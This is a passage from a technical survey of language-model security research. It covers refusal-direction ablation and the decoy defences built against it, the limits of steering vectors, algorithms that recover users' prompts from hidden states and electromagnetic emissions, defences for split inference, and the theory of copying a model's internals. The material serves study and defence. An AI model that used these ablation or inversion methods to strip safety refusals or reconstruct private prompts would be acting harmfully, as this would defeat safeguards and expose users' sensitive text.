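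The detector identifies harmful prompts, not edits to activations. Adding a steering vector after the layers it reads would leave its input unchanged, and anyone running an open model can switch the detector off. Jiang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because their altered models passed a probe they had not been trained to evade.

Muhamed and colleagues designed their defence for open models, where the attacker controls everything after release. They edit a few neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large decoy signal in a harmless direction, perpendicular to refusal. When an attacker subtracts the mean activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, the decoy accounts for most of the difference, so ablating that direction mostly removes the decoy.

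The defence cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept it below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Random perpendicular decoys left attack success at 72%, so the decoys had to be optimized against a simulated attacker.

Muhamed and colleagues raised attack success against the decoys to 65% by ablating one direction, estimating another and repeating this for up to eight rounds. The best of the defences that require retraining the model allowed 58% under the same attack. The decoys were also no better than those defences against jailbreaks that rephrase a request persuasively, which still worked 36% of the time. The tests assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no undefended copy, so decoys can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

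### What steering needs, and why it does not produce a copy

To make and use a steering vector, an attacker has to run the target model on chosen texts, read its hidden states at one layer and change them during later runs. Optimized perturbations usually also require gradients, and therefore access to the weights, and an attacker with that access doesn't need to extract the model. Someone who can reach only the activations, such as an insider on a server, might want a copy of the model, but a steering vector contains very little of the information needed to make one. In a model of width 4,096, the vector is just 4,096 numbers, the difference between two average activations. It has no effect without a model to add it to, and the attacker doesn't obtain the billions of weights that determine that effect.

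A steering vector that works may not be the direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that later layers may ignore some directions. If those layers used only the first entry of a two-dimensional hidden state, (3, 4) and (3, −10) would steer the model identically, and no test of its outputs could identify the "right" vector. The paper's proof covers small changes, for which the later layers behave almost linearly. It also treats one prompt at a time, and the ignored directions could differ between prompts.

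The experimental evidence is suggestive but weaker. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed its measured effect in two models and across five traits. Two ways of computing a sentiment vector for Llama-3.1-8B gave directions about 123 degrees apart but similar scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath take these results as evidence that many different vectors are equivalent, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

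To copy the later layers, an attacker would have to learn how they respond to many different hidden states, including all those produced by changes that were useless for steering.

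## Attacks that read activations to recover text

An attacker who can read activations but not change them can try to recover the user's prompt. Researchers long assumed this would be hard in deep layers, where each hidden state mixes information from many positions and encodes features more abstract than the original words. Some of the model's operations also seem to destroy information. Normalization turns (1, 7) and (10, 70) into the same vector, and attention replaces several value vectors with one average. If prompts could not be recovered from deep hidden states, split inference would keep them private, because the user's device sends the server only hidden states.

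### Why different prompts give different hidden states

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the function from a prompt to the hidden state at its last token is almost surely injective. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
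- The model is a transformer in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, and its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

"Almost surely" means that exceptions exist but have probability zero. For example, if two tokens have the embeddings (a, b) and (c, d), with a = c and b = d, then prompts that differ only in those two tokens give identical hidden states. Someone could choose such weights by hand, but the probability of drawing them at random from a continuous distribution is zero.

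The proof takes any two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the rest of the network, so that the hidden state depends only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give any pair the same hidden state still have no volume in total. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can't map a region with volume into one without.

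Normalization is compatible with this result because the theorem is about prompts, not arbitrary vectors. It would map two prompts' hidden states to the same vector only if they pointed in exactly the same direction, which almost never happens in a finite set of prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every possible next token to each. In Gemma 3 1B this gave 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

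Real models don't meet all the assumptions behind the injectivity guarantee. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the guarantee may fail when developers clip gradients or train in low precision, both of which are common. Finite precision also means that some long prompts must share a last-token state, although nobody has found such a pair. A hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits has 2^65,536 possible values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that at a length of about 3,900 tokens.

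### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Injectivity means that a hidden state determines the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the prompt. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers it for an attacker who knows the model's weights and has the hidden states for every position at one layer. The attacker might get these states from a leaked cache of the model's intermediate values or by running part of a shared inference system.

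SipIt uses the fact that each hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it. For the prompt "My least favorite TV show is", the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state at position 1, which identifies "My". It then keeps "My" fixed and tries candidates for position 2 until "least" matches, and so on.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so SipIt needs at most about a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt, whereas testing every possible prompt of that length would take about 10^94. SipIt uses gradients to try the most likely candidates first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense.

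### Noise, rounding and missing states

SipIt's guarantee tolerates some noise. If the two closest candidates for a position produce states 0.2 apart, an error shorter than 0.1 can't make a wrong candidate match better. But small errors add up across a wide vector. An error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 entries has a length of 0.64, more than the 0.62 that separated the closest pair of final states in Llama-3.1-8B.

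Rounding activations is more destructive than rounding weights, because nearby states can become identical. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits each, SipIt still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts. In von Strauss's tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, 8-bit activations caused no collisions, but 4-bit activations caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts to distinguish also moved closer together as prompts grew longer.

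An attacker may have only the last hidden state. By the theorem, this state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient recovery method to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) measures how much text can be decoded from that state.

### Inverting deep layers with and without the weights

Dong and colleagues' attacks predate SipIt and don't guarantee exact recovery. With access to the model's weights, they search for input vectors that reproduce the observed hidden states, then replace each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. This works in shallow layers but becomes unstable in deeper ones, where the gradients are enormous. For those layers, they build each input vector from about 4,000 basis vectors taken from the embedding table, which keeps the gradients manageable.

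The table shows results for 479 short prompts in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The F1 score measures how well the recovered tokens match the original ones, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Layer | Search method | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Free input vectors | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 75 | 27% |
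| 32 | Basis vectors | 56 | 4% |

This attack recovers fewer tokens from deeper layers, but it still recovers about half of them from the last layer. Since SipIt recovers prompts exactly from deep layers, the decline is due to the search method rather than a loss of information. Long prompts are vulnerable too. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 score of 87. Many errors were near misses, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

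An attacker who lacks the target's weights first checks whether the target derives from a known open model. Dong and colleagues could determine this almost perfectly from the target's hidden states. The attacker can then run the same search on the open model. When the target was a medical model fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, searching with the original Llama gave an F1 score of 32 on mental-health prompts. Training the original to imitate the target's hidden states raised the score to 43, far below the 91 or more that Dong and colleagues reached on such prompts when they attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its own weights.

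Training a second model to translate hidden states into text worked better and doesn't require the target model's weights. On short prompts similar to its training data, the translator recovered 61% exactly from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also transferred better between models: a translator trained on Llama 3.1 scored 79 on mental-health prompts when applied to Llama 3. It did much worse on coding prompts, which were unlike its training data.

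In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied why gradient-based searches fail. They inverted the last layer of GPT-2 small on ten-token prompts, optimizing a free vector for each position and choosing a real token only at the end. The standard settings recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps raised this to about 84%. With that change, raising the limit on candidate tokens tested per position from 2,000 to 10,000 increased it to 97.5%. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

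Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error selects the wrong token. The method almost perfectly recovered names, technical terms and digits, which are often the sensitive parts of a prompt. An attacker can check the result without the original text by running the recovered text through the model and comparing hidden states. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

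Similar attacks work on other kinds of data. *Inverting the Hidden* recovered text from split vision-language models with up to 99% token accuracy, along with approximate versions of the images. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) presents an attack on split models that recovers both prompts and replies.

### Hidden states from electromagnetic emissions

A user can avoid split inference by running the whole model locally, but the processor still emits signals that depend on the numbers it handles. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe next to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while it ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They recorded the signals during the roughly 22 milliseconds when the processor multiplied the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix W.

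They collected 120,750 recordings while the model generated one of 50 mostly health-related words. They turned each recording into an image of its frequencies over time and trained an image-recognition network to estimate all 2,048 entries of the hidden state. When they multiplied the estimate by the model's public W, the correct word ranked first among 128,256 tokens in 94.3% of test recordings. For words absent from the training recordings, the best version almost never ranked the correct word first, but placed it in the top 100 in 67% of cases.

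To recover the prompt, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a translator on about 2.55 million pairs of prompts and hidden states. They generated these pairs by running the public model in software, so this step needed no further recordings. SipIt would be unsuitable here because it needs accurate hidden states for every position, and the attacker has only a rough estimate for one. The translator recovered the sensitive word from 88.7% of 1,024 recordings. For example, given the estimate for a prompt asking the model to say "hello pregnancy", it produced "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim."

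This result is narrower than recovering arbitrary prompts. Every test prompt used the same sentence with a different word inserted, and the model was about to generate that word. The final hidden state would therefore encode it strongly even if it held little else about the prompt. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used a hardware trigger to mark the right moment in each recording, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Shielding the device or randomizing the order of its calculations could weaken the signal. Other researchers have used such emissions to recover a network's weights, a form of model extraction.

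### Defending split inference

The user's device can distort the hidden states before sending them as a defence, but the server needs much of the same information to continue the calculation. Dong and colleagues added noise to the input embeddings of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell below 40% before the noise had much effect on their translator. Zeroing at least 70% of the entries in each hidden state left the model little better than guessing, but the recovered text still resembled the original. Fan and Wang also found that noise and sparsification did little to stop their attack.

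Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, try to remove information about the prompt rather than blur it. They measure leakage as mutual information, I, the number of bits that the transmitted states reveal about the prompt. A result called Fano's inequality then limits any attack:

probability of exact recovery ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(number of possible prompts)

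For a six-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the denominator is 102 bits. If the hidden states reveal 50 bits about the prompt, no attacker can succeed more than 51/102, or half, of the time. This form of the bound assumes that all token sequences are equally likely. Real text is far more predictable, so an attacker who guesses well could exceed the bound.

The defence inserts a small network called an adapter after each of the four layers on the user's device. Each adapter compresses the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to as few as 256, then expands it again. The designers train the adapters to preserve the model's predictions while making a simulated attacker fail, and a setting λ controls the balance between the two.

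The adapter replaces the hidden state instead of adding a correction to it. If a defence adds half of the hidden state h to h, the server receives 1.5h and can divide by 1.5 to recover h. More generally, adding a correction leaves the mutual information unchanged whenever different hidden states stay different. In one test of a defence that adds a correction, the attacker it had trained against recovered about 50% of tokens, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85%.

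The table shows results against a newly trained attacker on LLaMA-2-7B, with compression to 256 numbers. Each cell gives the share of tokens recovered, followed by the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

| Text | No defence | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92%, 34 | 63%, 90 | 39%, 96 |
| Medical notes | 89%, 26 | 54%, 60 | 35%, 83 |
| Court cases | 97%, 7.8 | 54%, 12 | 35%, 31 |

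The defence roughly halves what this attacker recovers from medical notes and court cases, but it more than doubles perplexity on the medical notes and raises it by about half on the court cases. It adds less than 9% to the running time. Random noise strong enough to cut recovery from airline reviews to 17% raised perplexity above 2,500. The adapters also tend to hide rare words more than common ones, which helps because rare words, such as drug names and flight numbers, are often sensitive. In one airline review, the route "RUN-SEY" became "LAX-G and", while "very friendly staff" was unchanged.

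Compression alone doesn't provide this protection. At 16 bits each, 256 numbers can hold 4,096 bits, while identifying one of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15 bits. With the same compression at λ = 0.1, the attacker still recovered 84 to 93% of tokens. The protection therefore comes from training against an attacker that guesses each token from the hidden state at that token's position. A stronger attacker could also use later hidden states, which carry information about earlier tokens.

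Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, show that a failed attack can give false reassurance. They reanalysed four sets of experiments in which a user and a server trained a model together. In one, the test compared each hidden state with the next token instead of the current one, so it didn't measure recovery of the input. In another, the hidden states passed the privacy test, but the gradients the user's device also sent revealed more about the text. They also warn against treating a low estimate of mutual information as proof of safety, because many estimators give only a lower bound, and a useless one can return zero bits even when the server receives the private data itself.

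Encryption could prevent the server from seeing the hidden states at all, but Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite a running time of 14 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Dong and colleagues recommend processors with protected memory as a more immediate option.

### Why inversion rarely helps to copy a model

Most attackers who invert hidden states already have the weights of the model or of a closely related one. SipIt runs candidate tokens through the target model's layers, and the electromagnetic attack relies on a public copy of the model. A successful attack therefore recovers the user's text without revealing anything new about the model.

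Dong and colleagues' attack on the fine-tuned medical model comes closer to extraction because it trains the original Llama to imitate the target's hidden states, which produces a rough copy of the target's early layers. This copy improved text recovery only modestly. Their translator turns hidden states into text and can't compute the hidden states for a new prompt, so it isn't a copy of any part of the model. However, the attacker trains it on texts paired with the target's hidden states, and someone could use the same pairs to train a copy of the layers that produced those states.

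## What it means to copy a model's internal transformation

Someone who trains a copy on a target's hidden states has to decide whether the copy should match the target's weights, its hidden states, its outputs or only its accuracy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts extraction attacks by how closely the copy's outputs or weights have to agree with the target's. The table below adds representations as a separate goal.

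### Four goals

| Goal | What must match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The share of correct answers | Which answers are wrong |
| Matching outputs | The output for every possible input | The hidden states |
| Matching representations | The hidden states at a chosen layer for every input, up to a change of basis | How earlier layers compute them and how later layers use them |
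| Parameter recovery | The weights, up to symmetries such as reordering neurons | Only the labelling of internal quantities |

Recovering the weights achieves the other three goals, and matching every output guarantees the same accuracy. The other implications fail.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly but share no mistakes. They have the same accuracy, yet they disagree on 20 questions. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as agreement on a chosen set of inputs, including agreement on mistakes. High fidelity is hard to reach by training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the target's training data and settings, but the best copy agreed with the target on only 93.4% of inputs. The remaining disagreement came from randomness in training.

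Two models can also give identical outputs from different hidden states. If the last layer ignores the third entry of a hidden state, one model could store the prompt's length there and another could store the prompt's language. Conversely, two models can have identical hidden states and different outputs. In the toy model with four tokens, swapping the rows of W for tokens 2 and 3 does not change the hidden state (2, 1) but makes token 2 the most likely token. Matching the hidden states is still useful to an attacker, because the copy then has all the information that the target's last layer uses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this precise by treating representational similarity as the strictest kind of functional similarity, where the task is to reconstruct the input.

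Matching hidden states doesn't reveal the weights either. A copy with twice as many layers could produce the same final hidden states.

Even the second goal, matching every output, is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that return zero on almost all inputs. If each input number can take 256 values, a network with only 12 neurons in its hidden layer can have a nonzero region so small that finding it takes on the order of 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, queries. A language model that changes its behaviour only after a secret passphrase poses a similar problem. Checking whether two networks always agree is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights. An attacker can avoid these worst cases by making assumptions about the target.

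### Symmetries

The toy model also shows how different weights can give the same outputs for every prompt. Take the matrix

G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

which adds the second entry of a hidden state to the first, so that (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). If the earlier layers produce G g(p) instead of g(p), then replacing W with W G⁻¹ cancels the change. In each row of W, this subtracts the first entry from the second.

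| Token | Old row | New row | Old logit, from (2, 1) | New logit, from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | 1 | 1 |

The two versions can't be told apart from their outputs alone, but a steering vector must be converted to the new basis to have the same effect. The vector (−3, 1), which made token 2 the most likely, becomes G(−3, 1) = (−2, 1). Adding this to (3, 1) gives (1, 2) and the same steered logits as before, −1, 2, 1 and −3. Adding the old vector instead gives (0, 2) and logits of −2, 2, 0 and −4.

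Carlini and colleagues proved that a transformer without normalization produces the same logits if every matrix that writes to the residual stream is multiplied by any invertible matrix A, and every matrix that reads from the stream is multiplied by A⁻¹. This is why their algorithm can recover W only up to a change of basis.

Feed-forward layers also have symmetries. Reordering the neurons along with their input and output weights doesn't change the layer's output. If the nonlinear function is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves the output unchanged.

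An attention head's weights can be changed in more ways without affecting its output. The head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves the attention scores unchanged. The values can also be multiplied by a second invertible matrix if the head's output matrix reverses it. For a 128-dimensional head, the two matrices have 32,768 entries in total, which can take any values that keep the matrices invertible. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), two standard attention layers compute the same function only if they differ by nothing more than these changes and the order of their heads, except for a negligible set of weights.

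### Why normalization restricts the change of basis

Normalization rules out matrices like G. The vector (1, 7) normalizes to (0.2, 1.4), which G turns into (1.6, 1.4). Applying G first gives (8, 7), which normalizes to about (1.06, 0.93). The results differ because G changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

A rotation preserves length, so applying it before or after normalization gives the same result. For example, rotating (1, 7) by 90 degrees gives (−7, 1), which normalizes to (−1.4, 0.2), the rotated version of (0.2, 1.4). Reflections also preserve length, and matrices with this property are called orthogonal. At a width of 4,096, a general change of basis has about 16.8 million free parameters, while a rotation has about 8.4 million. In models that use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average entry before dividing by the vector's size, the rotation must also be compatible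 with that subtraction.

The learned factors that follow normalization, called gains, restrict rotation further. Suppose the gains are 3 and 1. Swapping them compensates for a 90-degree rotation, but a 45-degree rotation would require replacing them with the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. That matrix mixes the vector's two entries, while gains can only scale each entry separately.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if every pair of entries has different gains in at least one normalization layer, the only rotations and reflections left are those that reorder entries and flip their signs. All five public models that Sweeney checked met this condition.

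This restriction depends on how the developers write down the model. Multiplying each gain into the weights applied to the normalized vector, then setting the gain to 1, makes every rotation possible again. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, relies on this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) goes further and widens the residual stream without changing the model's function. An attacker who works from outputs therefore can't assume that the entries of a recovered hidden state correspond to those of the original.

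Sweeney showed the effect of ignoring such a symmetry. The test used an adapter, a small set of added weights that had taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. After Sweeney reordered the model's residual entries and flipped some of their signs, applying the same changes to the adapter kept its accuracy at 94.4%. Applying only the reordering lowered accuracy to 52.3%, no better than the model without the adapter.

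### When equal outputs imply equivalent representations

Under a condition called diversity, a model's outputs determine its final hidden state up to a change of basis. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) introduced this result for a broad class of models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that covers language models.

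Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and width d. The first has final hidden states g(p) and unembedding matrix W, and the second has g′(p) and W′. The first model satisfies diversity if its hidden states span all d dimensions and the differences between the rows of W do too. **If the first model satisfies diversity and both models give the same probability to every token after every prompt, then there is an invertible matrix A such that g(p) = A g′(p) for every prompt p.** Each difference between two rows of W then equals the corresponding difference for W′ multiplied on the right by A⁻¹.

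The proof uses the same subtraction that recovered the toy model's hidden state from its logprobs. Subtracting one token's logprob from another's cancels the unknown constant and leaves the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between two rows. Choose d such differences that point in independent directions, and stack them into a square matrix L. Do the same for the second model, using the same tokens, to get L′. Equal probabilities mean that

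L g(p) = L′ g′(p)

for every prompt. Since L is invertible, g(p) = L⁻¹L′ g′(p), so A is L⁻¹L′. If A were not invertible, it would squeeze all the hidden states g(p) into fewer than d dimensions, which diversity rules out.

In the toy model, subtracting row 2 from row 3 gives (1, 0), and subtracting row 1 from row 3 gives (0, 1), so L is the identity matrix. After the change of basis, the same subtractions give (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are the rows of G⁻¹. The theorem therefore gives g(p) = G⁻¹ g′(p), and G⁻¹ does turn (3, 1) back into (2, 1).

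Two models can produce identical outputs even though no matrix relates their hidden states, if their tokens' output rows lack diversity, meaning that the differences between the rows don't span the hidden space. *All or None* (2024) gives an example with three tokens whose rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences between these rows all lie along (0, 1), so they don't span the plane. A hidden state (a, b) produces the logits a, a + b and a − b. Adding anything to a shifts all three logits equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. One model could therefore leave a alone while another adds a nonlinear function of a, and their outputs would be identical.

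Diversity requires a vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens, which large language models easily have. The theorem allows the two models to differ in architecture and number of layers, but it requires their probabilities to be exactly equal, which a trained copy almost never achieves.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a copy's probabilities are from the target's. For one prompt, it is the target's logprob for each token minus the copy's, averaged over tokens with the target's probabilities as weights. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence over prompts can be arbitrarily small while the two models' final hidden states remain far from linearly related.

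A model with two-dimensional hidden states and four tokens, A to D, illustrates the proof. Each token's row of W has length ρ and points in a different one of the four compass directions. Every prompt has one correct next token, and the prompt's hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as that token's row. The second model is identical except that tokens B and C swap rows and their prompts swap hidden states.

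| Correct token | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | East |
| B | North | West |
| C | West | North |
| D | South | South |

No matrix turns the first model's hidden states into the second's. In the first model, the states for A and C point in opposite directions and add up to zero. Multiplying both by a matrix would keep their sum at zero, but in the second model they point east and north, so their sum is not zero.

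Both models give the correct token the same probability, because its row always lines up with the hidden state, and they differ only on the wrong tokens. After a prompt whose answer is A, the first model's logits for the four tokens are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, and the second's are ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. With ρ = 3, the correct token gets 91% probability and the KL divergence is 0.13. With ρ = 10, the correct token gets 99.99% and the divergence falls to 0.00045, although the hidden states are unchanged. The models' logprobs for token B now differ by 10, but KL weights that difference by the token's probability, which is less than 0.005%.

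Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two sets of hidden states after the best linear matching never rose above 0.001, whereas equivalent representations would have a correlation of 1.

Similar rearrangements occur in trained models. In one of two image classifiers with the same architecture, the hidden states for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other they lay between those for cars and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, and the correlation between their hidden states was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so they don't demonstrate the extreme case in the theorem. Their hidden states also had only two dimensions, which makes it harder for each class to have the same neighbours every time. Wider networks trained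 on a synthetic task learned more similar representations.

Language models often give only a few next tokens much probability, so KL gives little weight to most of the vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on logprobs that doesn't weight tokens by their probability. It divides each token's logprob by a measure of how much that logprob, relative to a reference token's, normally varies across prompts. It then subtracts one model's scaled logprobs from the other's and takes the token whose difference varies most from prompt to prompt. It also makes similar comparisons with the roles of prompts and tokens exchanged. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.3 while KL fell sharply.

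If the distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the width of the representations. This guarantee is weak for large models. At a width of 4,096, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 1/8,192, and even the small image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. The calculation also needs logprobs for every token but one, far more than commercial APIs return.

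*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by the same group (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses the ordinary distance between two models' centered logits. In the compass example this distance is ρ√2, so it grows as KL shrinks. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations, provided the rows of W are not close to failing the diversity condition. Students trained to match a teacher's logits ended up with representations closer to the teacher's than students trained on KL did.

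The follow-up also shows how small KL would have to be to give any guarantee. If neither model ever assigns a token a probability below τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With a vocabulary of 128,000, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, because the probabilities sum to one. Even at that limit, the factor in front of KL is about 71 million, so KL would have to be below roughly 0.000000014 to bring the logit distance below 1. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the requirement stricter.

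### What outputs leave undetermined below the last layer

The linear identifiability theorem covers only the final hidden state, which a single matrix maps to the logits. Earlier hidden states pass through nonlinear layers first. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the result to these earlier states for models that have learned the same overall function. They show that two such models' hidden states at a given layer nearly match, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the layers above roughly preserve distances. The possible mismatch is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L limits how much those layers stretch or shrink distances. This factor is already 0.14 if the layers change distances by up to 1%, and it is 1.7 if they can double them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult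 to test. It fails completely if changing the hidden state along some direction doesn't affect the later layers' output, which is also why steering vectors are ambiguous in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument.

Without such a condition, networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden states. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks that multiply the input by one matrix and then by another, with no nonlinearity in between. They found weights that solved a classification task perfectly while the hidden states for the different items formed the outline of an elephant. This is possible because the second matrix can decode almost any arrangement that keeps the information it needs. Requiring the smallest possible weights fixed the hidden states up to rotation and reflection. Hidden states are also constrained in networks that tolerate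 random errors in their weights. Training often penalizes large weights, so the hidden states of trained models may vary less than their outputs alone would allow.

Weights can also be undetermined for the simpler reason that no input distinguishes them from other weights. If a neuron's two inputs are always equal, as in (5, 5) or (2, 2), then input weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) produce the same result. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses a toy network to show how large this ambiguity can be. The network turns 8 numbers into a vector x with 64 entries, passes x through a feed-forward layer with 32 neurons, adds the result to x and normalizes the sum.

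The first matrix of the feed-forward layer has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights. The vectors x span only 8 of the 64 dimensions, so for each neuron the outputs can determine at most 8 numbers about its input weights. The other 56 are free, leaving 32 × 56 = 1,792 weights undetermined, or 87.5% of the matrix. Khilar made large changes to them, and the logits changed only by rounding error. The outputs also didn't determine the number of neurons. Adding two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights left every output unchanged, because their contributions cancelled.

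An attacker can still detect this layer from the model's outputs. The final hidden states span 40 dimensions but lie on a curved surface with only 8, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane. An attacker who has recovered the hidden states up to a rotation could estimate the dimension of that surface. Khilar estimated it at 7 to 8, which is enough to reveal a narrow nonlinear layer below but not to recover its weights.

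The figure of 87.5% comes from the design of the toy network. If the inputs filled 40 dimensions, 768 weights would be free for this reason, and if they filled all 64, none would. Carlini and colleagues found that the final hidden states of several open models, including LLaMA 65B, span nearly every available dimension. Inputs to earlier layers may also span nearly every dimension, in which case far fewer weights would be completely free. Many could still be hard to estimate, because hidden states may vary only slightly in some directions. Khilar leaves an impossibility theorem for realistic architectures as an open problem.

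The free weights matter to someone who plans to use a copy for representation-level attacks. Two versions of Khilar's network match on every ordinary input, but a steering vector can push x outside the 8 dimensions, where the two versions' neurons respond differently. The same steering vector can therefore affect a perfect functional copy and the target differently, even after the correct change of basis. Jiang and colleagues' audit gap is a related problem in trained language models.

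Outputs on a more complete set of inputs can determine more of the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that any feed-forward architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two has some weight settings that can be determined, up to the standard symmetries, from the network's outputs on all real-valued inputs.

But an attacker can't always tell whether a network's layers are identifiable by checking them one at a time. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs a network in which layers 1 and 2 are identifiable as a pair, and so are layers 2 and 3, but the three together are not. The first two layers produce such a limited range of values that the third layer's neurons never switch off. The third layer then acts like a plain matrix, so someone can mix its neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer without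 changing the network's output.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) listed the identifiability of deep nonlinear attention networks as an open problem. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (October 2026) proves that, apart from exceptional cases, the function a network computes determines each layer's score matrix, which combines the query and key weights, and the combined effect of the value matrices. This result includes softmax attention. One exception is a layer that makes the vectors at all positions identical, since the attention scores in later layers then have no effect. Even when the vectors remain distinct, repeated averaging makes the outputs less sensitive to some weights, so an attacker may need very precise measurements to recover weights that are identifiable in principle.

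The results for ReLU networks assume that the attacker can submit any vector of real numbers. The client of a split model can do that, but a customer who sends text can't.

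## What output probabilities reveal about the last layer

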